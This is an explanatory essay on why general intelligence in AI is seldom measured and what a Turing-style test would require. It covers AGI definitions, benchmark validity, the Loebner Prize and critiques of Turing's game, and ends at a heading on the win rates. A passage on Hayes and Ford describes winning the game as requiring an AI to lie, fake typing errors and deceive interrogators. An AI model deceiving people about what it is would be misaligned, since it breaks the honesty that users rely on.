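# Why general intelligence in AI is rarely measured, and what a Turing-style test for AGI would require

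## What a test of general intelligence is, and how Turing's game works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of the earlier use. A test of general intelligence is a way to find out whether a system can handle that full range of tasks, or how much of it. The most famous such test, and one of the oldest, is the "imitation game" that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties and tries to tell which is which. In the version relevant here, one party is a person and the other is a machine.

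No test of AGI is generally accepted, but in September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

### What people mean by AGI

The meaning of AGI has narrowed over time. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee and fixing a car. When robotics fell behind the rest of computing, most of the field dropped the physical tasks and kept the ones a person can do at a computer. More recently, some have kept only the "economically valuable" ones.

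That last version is close to the one in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI by performance at work: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The principles that OpenAI published in 2026 put less weight on AGI, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI with the human mind. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of mental ability. The paper takes ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from a standard psychological theory of human cognition. Each has a weight of 10%, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

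A third definition concerns learning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the home page of a set of puzzle benchmarks, describes AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, and it rejects the economic definition as an incorrect measure of intelligence. The learning definition judges a system by how little practice and prior knowledge it needs to learn something new.

These definitions can disagree about the same case. An ordinary well-educated adult meets the second definition automatically and the third easily, but on a natural reading fails OpenAI's, because nobody outperforms other people at most paid work. Conversely, a machine with enough stored know-how might take over most office work while being unable to form new long-term memories, and it would then score zero on one of the ten abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 did score zero on that ability in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues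 acknowledge the gap, saying that they measure human-level AI and leave "economy-level" AI to others.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under the family based on task performance. It did not support the claim under three others, and it was inconclusive under the economic family because evidence that machines were replacing labour was lacking. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight. It is harder to dispute that some of the argument over whether AGI exists is about which quantity to measure, and that better measurements of any one quantity will not end it.

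### A score and the thing it stands for

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of general intelligence, no one could observe it directly in a machine. Psychologists have the same problem with personality, and they call a property of this kind a construct. A test score is only evidence about the construct.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the property a benchmark is meant to measure from the task and the metric. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In the benchmark GSM8K, the property is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school math word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports a claim about the property, and it can be low even when every answer is marked correctly. The paper reviews 445 benchmarks for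 language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) and finds that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) observes that the field mostly reports benchmark results as if they were the capability itself, although users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular set of problems.

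*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes an extra difficulty in testing general intelligence. Skill at any one task depends heavily on prior knowledge and experience, so a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge by hand, can give a system as much skill at that task as they like. The resulting score doesn't measure how well the system would handle a task nobody had prepared it for.

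A program can score close to the human average on IQ tests without being generally intelligent. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that looked for keywords in a question, such as "number" and "sequence", used them to guess the question type, and applied a ready-made rule. It averaged about 96 over twelve IQ tests, where the human average is around 100. Yet it had no rules for several common kinds of question, and a small change in wording could defeat it. Sanghi and Dowe had to retype most of the questions into a form it could accept.

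According to *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), IQ tests work tolerably well on people because we can safely assume that a person is not just a collection of special-purpose methods for answering IQ questions. We can assume the same even of an ape, but not of a computer.

Today's models are vastly broader than a keyword matcher, but they can still score high on some tasks and very low on others. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) tested leading models on 85 visual problems, such as following a tangled rope from one end to the other. Claude Fable 5, which then topped most leaderboards for reasoning and coding, solved 3.5% of them without tools, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures may well be out of date, but it is still a mistake to infer a model's score on one kind of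 task from its score on another.

### Turing's imitation game

One way to avoid relying on a fixed list of questions is to let an interrogator ask anything. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing and wanted to replace it with something people could in principle try out. He began with a parlour game that involves no machine.

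Three people play: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both, then must say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. Asked about the length of his hair, he might describe a shingled cut with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, though insisting that she is the woman helps little because the man can do the same. All answers are typewritten so that the interrogator can't judge by voice.

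Now a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as in the game between a man and a woman. The original test therefore compares two error rates, one of them from a game played entirely by humans. Later in the paper, Turing restates the game with a man in the part of B, so the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human. People now call this version the Turing test. Turing called the hidden players "witnesses", and researchers have kept the word.

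The typed channel also separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, so that a machine is not disadvantaged by lacking a human face or skin. The interrogator may raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines, saying they never could write poetry), the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a move in a chess endgame. The witness takes about thirty seconds to answer the sum and gives 105,621, which is too low by a hundred. The interrogator cannot demand a practical demonstration, so a witness may boast of strength or heroism without having to prove it.

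Sanghi and Dowe think this freedom explains why their program could manage IQ tests but would fail at Turing's game. Someone giving an IQ test essentially reads out a list of questions, whereas an interrogator can notice something odd in an answer and choose the next question accordingly.

Turing saw that a machine might lose the game even though it does something that deserves to be called thinking, because its thinking is very unlike a person's. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. Losing is therefore weak evidence that a machine cannot think. Legg and Hutter report a blunter complaint, that the game tests humanness rather than intelligence, since a good player has to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle doubted that even winning proves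 much, arguing that a machine might appear intelligent without being so, for instance by looking up its replies in an impossibly large table. As Legg and Hutter point out, that argument applies equally to any test based only on outward behaviour, including most intelligence tests.

### The 70% forecast

Turing believed that by about 2000, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the parties correctly after five minutes of questions. He expected this to require about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, or roughly 125 megabytes.

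Turing offered the 70% figure as a forecast, not a pass mark. He introduced it as one of his own beliefs and went on to defend publishing conjectures, provided the reader can tell them from proved facts. The figure would also be a strange pass mark, because interrogators who are right 70% of the time mistake the machine for the human in only 30% of games, whereas guessing would produce 50%. It is also a different standard from the comparison of error rates that opens the paper. Turing suggested using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics, but he never said how many interrogators to use or what result would settle the matter.

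### Three parties or two

Modern experimenters run the game in two formats. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used three parties, as Turing did. The interrogator used a split screen to talk to a human witness and an AI witness, opened both conversations, and after five minutes had to say which witness was the human. Jones and Bergen report a win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Each game has exactly one winner, so guessing would give a win rate of 50%.

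In the two-party format, the interrogator talks to a single hidden partner and judges whether it is a person or a machine. Jones and Bergen had used this format a year earlier, also with five-minute conversations, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). Language models have passed in both formats, but the three-party game is probably harder for the machine, and Jones and Bergen give two reasons. The interrogator can compare the machine directly with a real person instead of relying on a mental picture of how people talk. The interrogator also knows that exactly one of the witnesses is human. The two-party game has no such guarantee, so a trusting interrogator can judge every partner to be human.

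In a two-party test, an interrogator who always says "human" gives the machine a perfect score, and one who suspects everybody gives it zero. The machine's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for real people, which can be surprisingly low. In the 2024 experiment, interrogators judged humans to be human only 67% of the time.

### What a test should be like

In their 2007 survey Legg and Hutter rated eleven proposed tests of machine intelligence, Turing's among them, against a list of desirable properties.

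| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Valid | It captures intelligence and not some related quantity |
| Informative | It yields a number, or several, instead of a bare pass or fail |
| Wide range | It covers everything from low intelligence to superintelligence |
| General | It applies to anything from a fly to a learning algorithm |
| Dynamic | It takes direct account of learning and adapting over time |
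| Unbiased | It favours no culture or species |
| Fundamental | It needs no revision as technology and knowledge change |
| Formal | It has a precise definition, ideally a mathematical one |
| Objective | It does not depend on the opinions of human judges |
| Fully defined | It leaves no part unspecified |
| Universal | It does not take human beings as the centre |
| Practical | It runs quickly and automatically |

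They called some of their ratings debatable, and one of the eleven tests was their own. Still, the list shows where Turing's game is weak. The game gives a yes or no result, the result depends on who the judges are, and the test is about as human-centred as a test can be.

The properties also conflict with each other, so anyone designing a test has to decide which ones to give up. Legg and Hutter's own measure has an exact mathematical definition that does not refer to people, but it relies on a quantity that no computer can calculate, so nobody can run it as defined. All three definitions of AGI above mention humans, so a test faithful to any of them cannot be universal in Legg and Hutter's sense.

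Legg and Hutter complained in 2007 that researchers had largely ignored the alternatives to Turing's test. Nineteen years later, Burnell, Legg and colleagues wrote that there was still no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI. General intelligence was one of AI's founding ambitions, so why did the field put so little work into measuring it? And what would a test need before we could conclude from a pass that a machine had general intelligence?

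## Why so little work went into measuring general intelligence

When Legg and Hutter collected tests of machine intelligence in 2007, they could find no earlier general survey, and they wrote that almost no AI research aimed at passing Turing's test. By 2021, when McPherson reviewed the proposals in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, there were several surveys and many inventive tests. One test required a machine to found a successful business, and another required it to produce things that its own creators could not explain. McPherson complained that none of the inventors of the pass-or-fail tests had specified the conditions and rules exactly enough for someone else to run them.

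Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, described a similar gap between proposing tests and using them. Turing's test had dropped out of AI researchers' everyday vocabulary. Some formal measures of intelligence had influenced thinking about the subject, but few researchers had adopted them. At least six papers, a workshop and a magazine's special issue had appeared under the title "Beyond the Turing Test" or something close to it. Researchers agreed that the field should move beyond the test but disagreed about what should replace it.

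AI researchers do spend time on testing in general. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published the findings of a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who also surveyed 475 of their colleagues, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). AAAI (2025) reported that about 90% of respondents spent more than a tenth of their working time on evaluation, and 30% spent more than three tenths. Yet 75% agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research, and only 8% disagreed. The survey covered AI systems of every kind, so it doesn't show how much of that time went into general intelligence. It does suggest that researchers lacked good methods more than effort, since 40% chose the lack of suitable methodologies as the biggest challenge in evaluation.

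In 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that existing efforts to measure general intelligence covered only part of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. They saw large gaps in tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). The gap in learning is the most surprising, because some definitions of AGI are almost entirely about the ability to learn.

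### Why narrow tasks won

Researchers had good reasons to prefer narrow tasks, which had several advantages that Turing's game lacked. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes how researchers tested language programs at the time, using limited tasks such as transcribing a spoken request or answering a typed question from a database. They could score the results in several ways without relying on the opinions of lay judges, and they could set the difficulty just beyond what current programs managed. Funding agencies pressed for such evaluations, and whole conferences dealt with them.

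Narrow tasks also supplied a steady series of results. Hernández-Orallo describes a cycle in which researchers set a challenge, solve it and replace it. Once programs matched people on CIFAR10, a set of images to classify, researchers moved on to the harder CIFAR100, and SuperGLUE replaced the language benchmark GLUE in the same way. In *A test of artificial intelligence*, Eisenstein quotes Samuel Bowman, who helped build both language benchmarks, as saying that models reached human level on such tests "basically as fast as we came up with them". To test more broadly, a large collaboration assembled BIG-Bench, a set of around 200 tests, in 2022. By the time it came out, Google's model PaLM already beat humans on nearly two-thirds of them. Throughout this cycle, researchers could report progress without settling what a high score implied about general intelligence.

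The term AGI began partly as a protest against this way of working. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that it became popular around 2000 among researchers who thought their colleagues had become too absorbed in single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI then, took the term as an insult to everyone else. She pointed out that many of the supposedly narrow projects later helped to advance machine intelligence. Bryson has a point. If work on narrow tasks was the quickest way to build more general systems, neglecting the measurement of generality may have done the field less harm than it seems.

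Researchers probably also worried about their reputations. AI had gone through several "winters", periods when funders and other scientists lost faith after the field had promised too much. According to AAAI, the community learned to avoid speculating about the future, and before the 2010s boom many machine learning researchers would not call their work artificial intelligence. A proposal to measure progress toward human-level machines would have sounded like the earlier promises they wanted to distance themselves from.

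### The Loebner Prize

As long as every machine failed Turing's test, the test could not tell a promising program from a hopeless one. Legg and Hutter concluded that it offered little guidance for research. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* also criticizes the test for being all or nothing and giving no idea of what partial success would look like. The first people to stage the game as a public contest tried to solve this problem by making the game easier, and their contest did lasting damage to the format.

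The first Loebner Prize competition took place on 8 November 1991 at Boston's Computer Museum. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had endowed the prize, and Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, served as a referee. The organisers knew that no program could pass as human in an open conversation, so they restricted each witness, whether program or human, to a single topic and told the interrogators to converse naturally, "without trickery or guile". They chose ten interrogators with no special expertise in computer science from people who had answered a newspaper advertisement. The interrogators questioned six programs and two humans for about seven minutes each. The organisers had planned for four humans and fifteen minutes, but some rented computers failed. Each interrogator then ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between those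 they judged to be machines and those they judged to be people.

The two humans ranked highest on average, but five of the ten interrogators judged the best program to be human. Across all six programs, the interrogators made that mistake in 8 of 60 judgments. Three of them took Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a machine. At least one did so because they thought no human would know that much about him.

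The winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, mostly repeated the interrogator's words with the pronouns swapped and added stock jokes. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which played a psychotherapist, had used the same technique in the mid-1960s. Weintraub cleverly registered "whimsical conversation" as his topic, so nonsense that would have made a rival program look broken made his look whimsical. When Shieber asked him afterwards how an interrogator could have unmasked the program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and waiting to see whether the program repeated it later, but the rule against trickery forbade this.

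Robert Epstein, who had organised the event, concluded that the field had made little progress in 25 years. Shieber thought this was a mistake and explained why with an imaginary annual prize, founded in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. With only a year until the next contest, nobody has time to discover how wings work, so everyone builds bigger springs, and 25 years later the committee reports that flight has made no progress. Science relevant to flight would have advanced in the meantime, but the contest results could not have shown it. A real prize for human-powered flight, which Henry Kremer founded in 1959, did succeed, and a team won it in 1977. By then the task was only just beyond existing technology.

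In Shieber's view, serious researchers stayed away from Loebner's contest because they saw that trying to win it would not advance the field. The number of programs fell from six to three in the second year, and Weintraub won again. Such contests still had a poor reputation in 2014. Hernández-Orallo recounts that after another Turing test that year, Moshe Vardi, editor-in-chief of a leading computing magazine, said the event had only strengthened his judgement that the test "says little about machine intelligence".

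The organisers of the Loebner Prize removed the interrogator's freedom to raise almost any subject, so they discredited a short, polite game with untrained interrogators and a topic of the program's choosing, rather than Turing's format itself. Shieber saw no simple fix, because any test easy enough for the programs of the day invited tricks. The narrow benchmarks that funders preferred had the same problem. At the annual Message Understanding Conferences, where teams competed at a restricted language task, entrants had drifted from sophisticated language processing toward spotting keywords and filling in templates.

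### "Actively harmful"

The case against Turing's test got harsher in 1995, when Hayes and Ford argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that following Turing's vision was now "actively harmful" to AI. They objected partly to the test's experimental design. A machine passes when the interrogators fail to find a difference between it and a person, and psychology students learn early never to design an experiment whose aim is to detect nothing. However many interrogators fail, a critic can reply that a sharper one would have asked a question that exposed the machine.

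They also explained why the game measures partial progress so badly. A player that doesn't sound human in a tenth of its remarks will lose almost every time, because one such remark is enough to lose. The win rate could in principle rise gradually, but on this argument it would stay near zero until the machine was almost perfect, giving researchers little guidance during the period when they would have wanted it.

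The game also requires skill at deception. To win the three-party version, a machine has to persuade the interrogator that the other witness is the machine, which means keeping track of the impression it is making and lying when necessary. One Loebner winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human speed. Hayes and Ford said that a research programme built on this would end in "an artificial con artist".

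The harm they had in mind was that AI researchers and the public refused to recognize the field's successes. Expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to problems such as tax preparation, worked and sold well, but people called them brittle because they were useless outside their own domain, a complaint nobody makes about other machines. Cameras and photocopiers contained AI techniques that their makers didn't call AI. A 1994 article in *The Atlantic* described traditional AI as "a backwater at best", largely because no program could hold a convincing conversation.

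Hayes and Ford compared all this with the history of flight. For centuries, people who wanted to fly imitated birds. They built flapping wings, stuck on feathers and sometimes attached a beak, and a 1911 textbook still showed flapping wings. This was reasonable while nobody knew which features mattered, but progress came from people who gave up imitation and set functional goals. The Wright brothers separated the problems of power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability, and pitch and yaw control, then solved them one at a time with equipment that didn't resemble birds, such as box kites and launch catapults. Engineers found the airfoil, the wing shape that generates lift, by experimenting with artificial flyers, and only afterwards recognised it in a gull's wing. The resulting aircraft can fly at three times the speed of sound but can't land on a branch, and Hayes and Ford concluded that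 none would ever pass "the Turing Test for flight".

A bird-like standard would have been useless to the Wrights, but anyone could see whether their machine stayed up and measure how far it went. Intelligence has no equally obvious measure, so someone who stops comparing machines with people has to find another standard. Hayes and Ford did not offer one. They wanted AI researchers to build tools that extend human thinking instead of aiming for a complete artificial person, and that work doesn't need a general test. Their paper therefore helps explain both why researchers abandoned Turing's test and why so few felt any need to replace it.

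Later events cast doubt on their claim that a truly human-like program "would be nearly useless". Large language models learn by imitating human writing. Some of them now pass for human in conversation, and people use the same models to write software. Hernández-Orallo notes that imitation has become a principle behind much of machine learning. In one popular method, a program generates images while a second program tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Some researchers call this "Turing learning" because it closely resembles Turing's game.

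### Who would pay for it?

Tests that involve people are expensive, though cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. McPherson points out that someone has to pay the judges, that the work is many orders of magnitude slower than automatic scoring, and that other researchers will struggle to replicate a result that depends on particular people's opinions. The first Loebner contest received $80,000 in grants, on top of a $1,500 prize, and produced 80 short conversations. A test that compares machines with people also needs a decent sample of people to do the same tasks. Still, only 18% of respondents to the AAAI survey named cost and time as the biggest challenge in evaluation, less than half the share who named missing methods.

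Developers' incentives are harder to document. McPherson conceded that narrow AI was more economically useful than work on AGI, which gives companies one reason to fund narrow AI instead. In the AAAI survey, only 58% of respondents thought that organisations would hesitate to deploy AI without more compelling evaluation. The panel took this, together with the complaints about rigour, as a sign of concern that companies were rushing products into use. If customers buy AI without better evaluation, developers have little commercial reason to fund a better test.

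Companies have also made independent measurement harder. In 2023, outside researchers did not know what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, so they could not rule out that the model had already seen the test questions. Its performance also changed between versions, so new results could not be reliably compared with published ones. Eisenstein reported that the AI researcher Gary Marcus called such corporate practice "a disaster for science". This does not prove that companies avoid measuring general intelligence, but they have little reason to support an independent test of it. They can already advertise high scores on familiar benchmarks and announce AGI without any test, and an independent test could show that their models fall short.

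### Disagreement about what to measure

Some researchers think the underlying problem is the concept of general intelligence itself. Hawkins (2025) writes in *Improving AGI Evaluation* that existing definitions are good enough to inspire research but may be too ambiguous to support a universal test. Hawkins adds that the field has mostly built artificial tasks from intuitions about intelligence, and that these tasks have a poor record. When a machine masters one, people tend to decide that the task never required intelligence. Hawkins would rather test whether a system can do real work reliably.

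Researchers can measure general intelligence without agreeing on what it is, because each can choose a definition, state it and measure that. Hendrycks and colleagues did this when they took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which they consider the best-supported model of human cognition. Anyone who rejects their result can say which ability or weight is wrong. A definition also needs specific tests. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AI levels, running from "No AI" through "Emerging" and "Competent" up to "Superhuman". They placed ChatGPT at "Emerging" but, as Scientific American observed, did not specify which tasks to use or how many tasks make a system general. The lack of an agreed definition explains why no single test has won general acceptance, but not why researchers worked out so few tests for any definition.

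Sanghi and Dowe's keyword matcher scored close to the human average on IQ tests, but such a score means less for a machine than for a person. Ben Goertzel, whose book on AGI had helped to spread the term, explained why in a discussion prompted by Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* People who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, but the programs of the time that solved verbal analogies could do nothing else of use. An IQ score is informative about a person because psychologists have found these correlations in people, and we can't assume they hold for machines.

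In response, McPherson proposes keeping the psychologists' method but replacing their questions. A tester would build a broad battery of tasks that neither the system nor its makers have seen, then check statistically whether the scores predict how well the system does on later tasks. This answers the objection in principle, as long as the tasks stay hidden and someone runs the check.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared language models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles did not necessarily rank higher on LMArena. Votes presumably reflect style and friendliness as well as ability, so the mismatch doesn't show whether the puzzles or the votes are the poorer guide to general intelligence.

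### Whose weights?

Even someone who assembles a broad set of tasks must decide how much each one counts toward a single score. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) lists the subjective choice of tasks among the main faults of existing tests, and Legg and Hutter regarded choosing and weighting tasks as one of the central unsolved problems in building an intelligence test.

The choice of weights can decide which system ranks higher. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in understanding people, while another scores 60 and 75. With equal weights, the first leads by 70 to 67.5. If understanding people counts double, the second leads by 70 to about 63. Goertzel made this point in response to a commenter who proposed generating lots of tests by machine. He argued that the generator has to draw the tests from some distribution, and different distributions will favour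 different systems.

There are a few ways to deal with the choice of weights. If one system beats another on every task, the weights don't matter. Legg and Hutter's own measure, universal intelligence, weights each environment by its simplicity. This replaces opinions about importance with a mathematical rule, but the rule itself has to be justified. Burnell and colleagues report a profile instead of a total, with a separate result for each of ten mental faculties. A profile is less misleading than an average, but it is still partly arbitrary. Testers have to combine several tasks into a score for, say, reasoning, and anyone who wants to declare a pass must decide how high the profile has to be and whether a single low score is disqualifying.

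Weighting is a problem, but other measures have it too. Economists who compile a consumer price index have to decide how much bread counts relative to rent. They publish their weights, and the index remains useful even though people argue about them.

### Goertzel and Wigmore's ten components

Goertzel and Wigmore defended a more radical idea, that a good test of partial progress toward AGI might be impossible for anyone to design. They found it easier to think of tests for fully achieved AGI, such as passing as human in conversation or earning a university degree. But they did not know how to tell whether a system was 25% or 75% of the way there. For every intermediate test they considered, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen or answering questions about a story, some researchers thought it captured the core of the problem and others thought a narrow program could game it.

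They explained this with a simplified example in which human-level AGI needs ten components that work closely together. A system with all ten is as capable as a person. A system with eight is dramatically impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. They called this dependence "cognitive synergy". If they are right, capability doesn't grow in proportion to the work done, and a team that has correctly built six of the ten components has made a lot of progress but has almost nothing to demonstrate.

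That alone would make progress hard to see, but the argument also depends on a second assumption. Goertzel and Wigmore supposed that for any particular task, someone can write a program that is much simpler than any six of the components and does the task better. They thought this plausible because a component that must cooperate with nine others needs extra flexibility, which makes it harder to build than a tool with one job. In their own project, OpenCog, integrating a process with the others usually took more work than preparing a similar process for use by itself. If both assumptions hold, a narrow program will beat a partly built AGI on every intermediate test, even though the AGI team may be much closer to the goal.

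They concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry too much about producing impressive intermediate results, since two-thirds of a human brain may not be much use either. This conclusion suited them because their own AGI project was unfinished. To their credit, they recognized that it might look self-serving, admitted that they had proved nothing, and said they would celebrate if someone found a good measure.

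In an immediate reply, Russell Wallace objected that any single task would be a poor test of general intelligence, and proposed a test combining many different tasks. His objection exposes a weakness in the argument. Goertzel and Wigmore assumed that for each task some narrow program does better than the unfinished AGI, but a different program may be needed each time, so it doesn't follow that any one narrow program would beat the AGI across a hundred tasks. A developer who knew the tasks could bundle a hundred programs together, but the bundle would have no obvious advantage if the testers kept the tasks secret. Goertzel answered Wallace by raising the problem of how to weight the tasks, which is a different and milder objection.

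Goertzel was less persuaded by two other suggestions. Josh Jordan proposed the Hutter Prize, a contest in compressing text, on the theory that good compression requires knowledge of the world. Goertzel thought that contestants would make small gains by tweaking existing compressors, as Loebner entrants had with tricks, and that there would still be no results between those gains and general intelligence. Richard Loosemore wanted to see how a system had learned a skill as well as the skill itself. Goertzel pointed out that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the system reveal it step by step, as if it were learning.

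Incomplete general systems have turned out to be useful, contrary to the idea that they can do hardly anything. GPT-4 had no long-term memory and could not plan ahead before producing an answer, according to Eisenstein, yet it could write code, compose stories and solve riddles. Synergy may still matter at the top of the scale, where one missing ability could hold back many others. But the case against measuring partial progress depends on the steep collapse in the ten-component example, which doesn't describe the systems people later built.

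### Measuring generality without "intelligence"

Dhar and colleagues offer a way around the arguments over what intelligence is. They think people who test AI for intelligence usually combine three separate assumptions. "Generality" is the idea that a system should do well across a broad range of tasks. "Stability" is the idea that some fixed set of tasks represents the whole range. "Realism" is the idea that good performance comes from an underlying property, intelligence, that a system really has. They argue that a tester needs to assume only generality.

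Their formal version has a collection of tasks, possibly infinite, and a probability distribution Q that determines how likely each task is to come up. A model gets a score between 0 and 1 on every task, and its generality is its expected score on a task drawn at random from Q. The definition includes no mental faculties and no permanent list of tasks.

They illustrate it with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer optimises average performance over all three sports and gets a versatile robot. Another decides that only handball and badminton matter and gets a robot that is hopeless at polo. The last engineer looks for an "athletic intelligence" from which skill at every sport would follow, and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The argument is rather thin, because the successful engineer knew in advance that the robot would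 have to play polo, and Dhar and colleagues assert the last engineer's failure without demonstrating it. The example does show that one can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden faculty, and they strictly need only that point.

They recognise that two systems may have the same mean score even though one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty, h, and plot the share that a system solves at each level, ψ(h). From this curve they calculate a spread, S, using S² = ∫(h − h̄)²ψ(h)dh, where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks solved, and they propose 1/S as a direct measure of generality. A system that solves nearly everything up to some level and little beyond it has a smaller spread, and so scores higher on generality, than one with scattered successes.

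This second measure makes sense only alongside one that records how far up the difficulty scale a system gets. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has an S² of 1/12, so its generality is about 3.5. One that solves every task up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder has an S² of 64/12 and a generality of about 0.43. By this formula, the weaker system is eight times as general, even though the stronger one solves all the same tasks and many harder ones.

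Q is the larger difficulty, because Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, and somebody has to decide what it should represent. This is the weighting problem again. Still, their argument removes one reason for not measuring, since a tester can find out how much a system can do without first settling whether intelligence is a real property.

The most sweeping objection is that general intelligence doesn't exist. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, and she called AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan". She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that some abilities interfere with each other. Young children learn fast because their minds are so changeable, but this also makes them poor at long-term planning. The cognitive neuroscientist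 Gary Lupyan doubts the evidence from IQ tests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which many psychologists attribute to a common factor called *g*. Lupyan thinks the tests reflect what a culture happens to value and teach at the time. Schoolchildren today pass calculus courses that almost no one could have passed a few centuries ago, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors.

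If Gopnik and Lupyan are right, there is no single inner quantity for a test of general intelligence to measure. But AGI depends on how many kinds of task a system can handle, which doesn't require such a quantity. A machine could handle them with one flexible mechanism or with hundreds of cooperating ones. Gopnik's point about conflicting abilities is a reason to doubt that any system could be the best at everything. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that a machine could match people, since people face the same conflicts and still manage both to learn and to plan.

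### What still holds in 2026

Proposals for measuring general intelligence are no longer scarce. Besides the frameworks of Hendrycks, Burnell and their colleagues, there is new interest in Turing's own format, which the subtitle of *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) presents as a foundation for evaluating AGI. When Burnell and colleagues announced their framework on Google's blog in March 2026, they admitted that empirical tools for measuring general intelligence were lacking and launched a public competition to build some. Researchers are also mostly no longer embarrassed by the subject. AAAI's panel observed that recent advances had turned some futuristic speculation into ordinary research questions.

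The proposals are still hard to carry out. Burnell and colleagues found that many of the better benchmarks were entirely public, so their questions or answers may have been in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. A broad, hidden set of tasks with a proper human comparison remains expensive, and developers still gain little by paying for one that might embarrass them. Researchers at DeepMind, itself a developer, want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. Anyone measuring general intelligence must also still choose a definition and a set of weights, although the replies to Goertzel and Wigmore, and to Gopnik, suggest that this is a reason to state those choices openly rather than give up.

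Many tests treat human performance as the upper limit, and *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* points out that such a test stops being applicable once machines surpass people at the task. This problem has grown worse as machines have improved. But the same progress has removed the oldest practical objection to Turing's game, which was that it gave researchers no guidance as long as every machine failed it. Language models have now passed it.

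## What the Turing test showed when language models passed it

In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, released the first experiment in which a machine passed Turing's three-party game. Interrogators had identified older language models in that game more than 90% of the time. In the easier two-party game, GPT-4 had already passed as human in 54% of conversations and GPT-4o in 77%, when a prompt told them what sort of person to play. The journal version, published in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a fifteen-minute game because five minutes might have been too short to expose a machine.

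### The win rates

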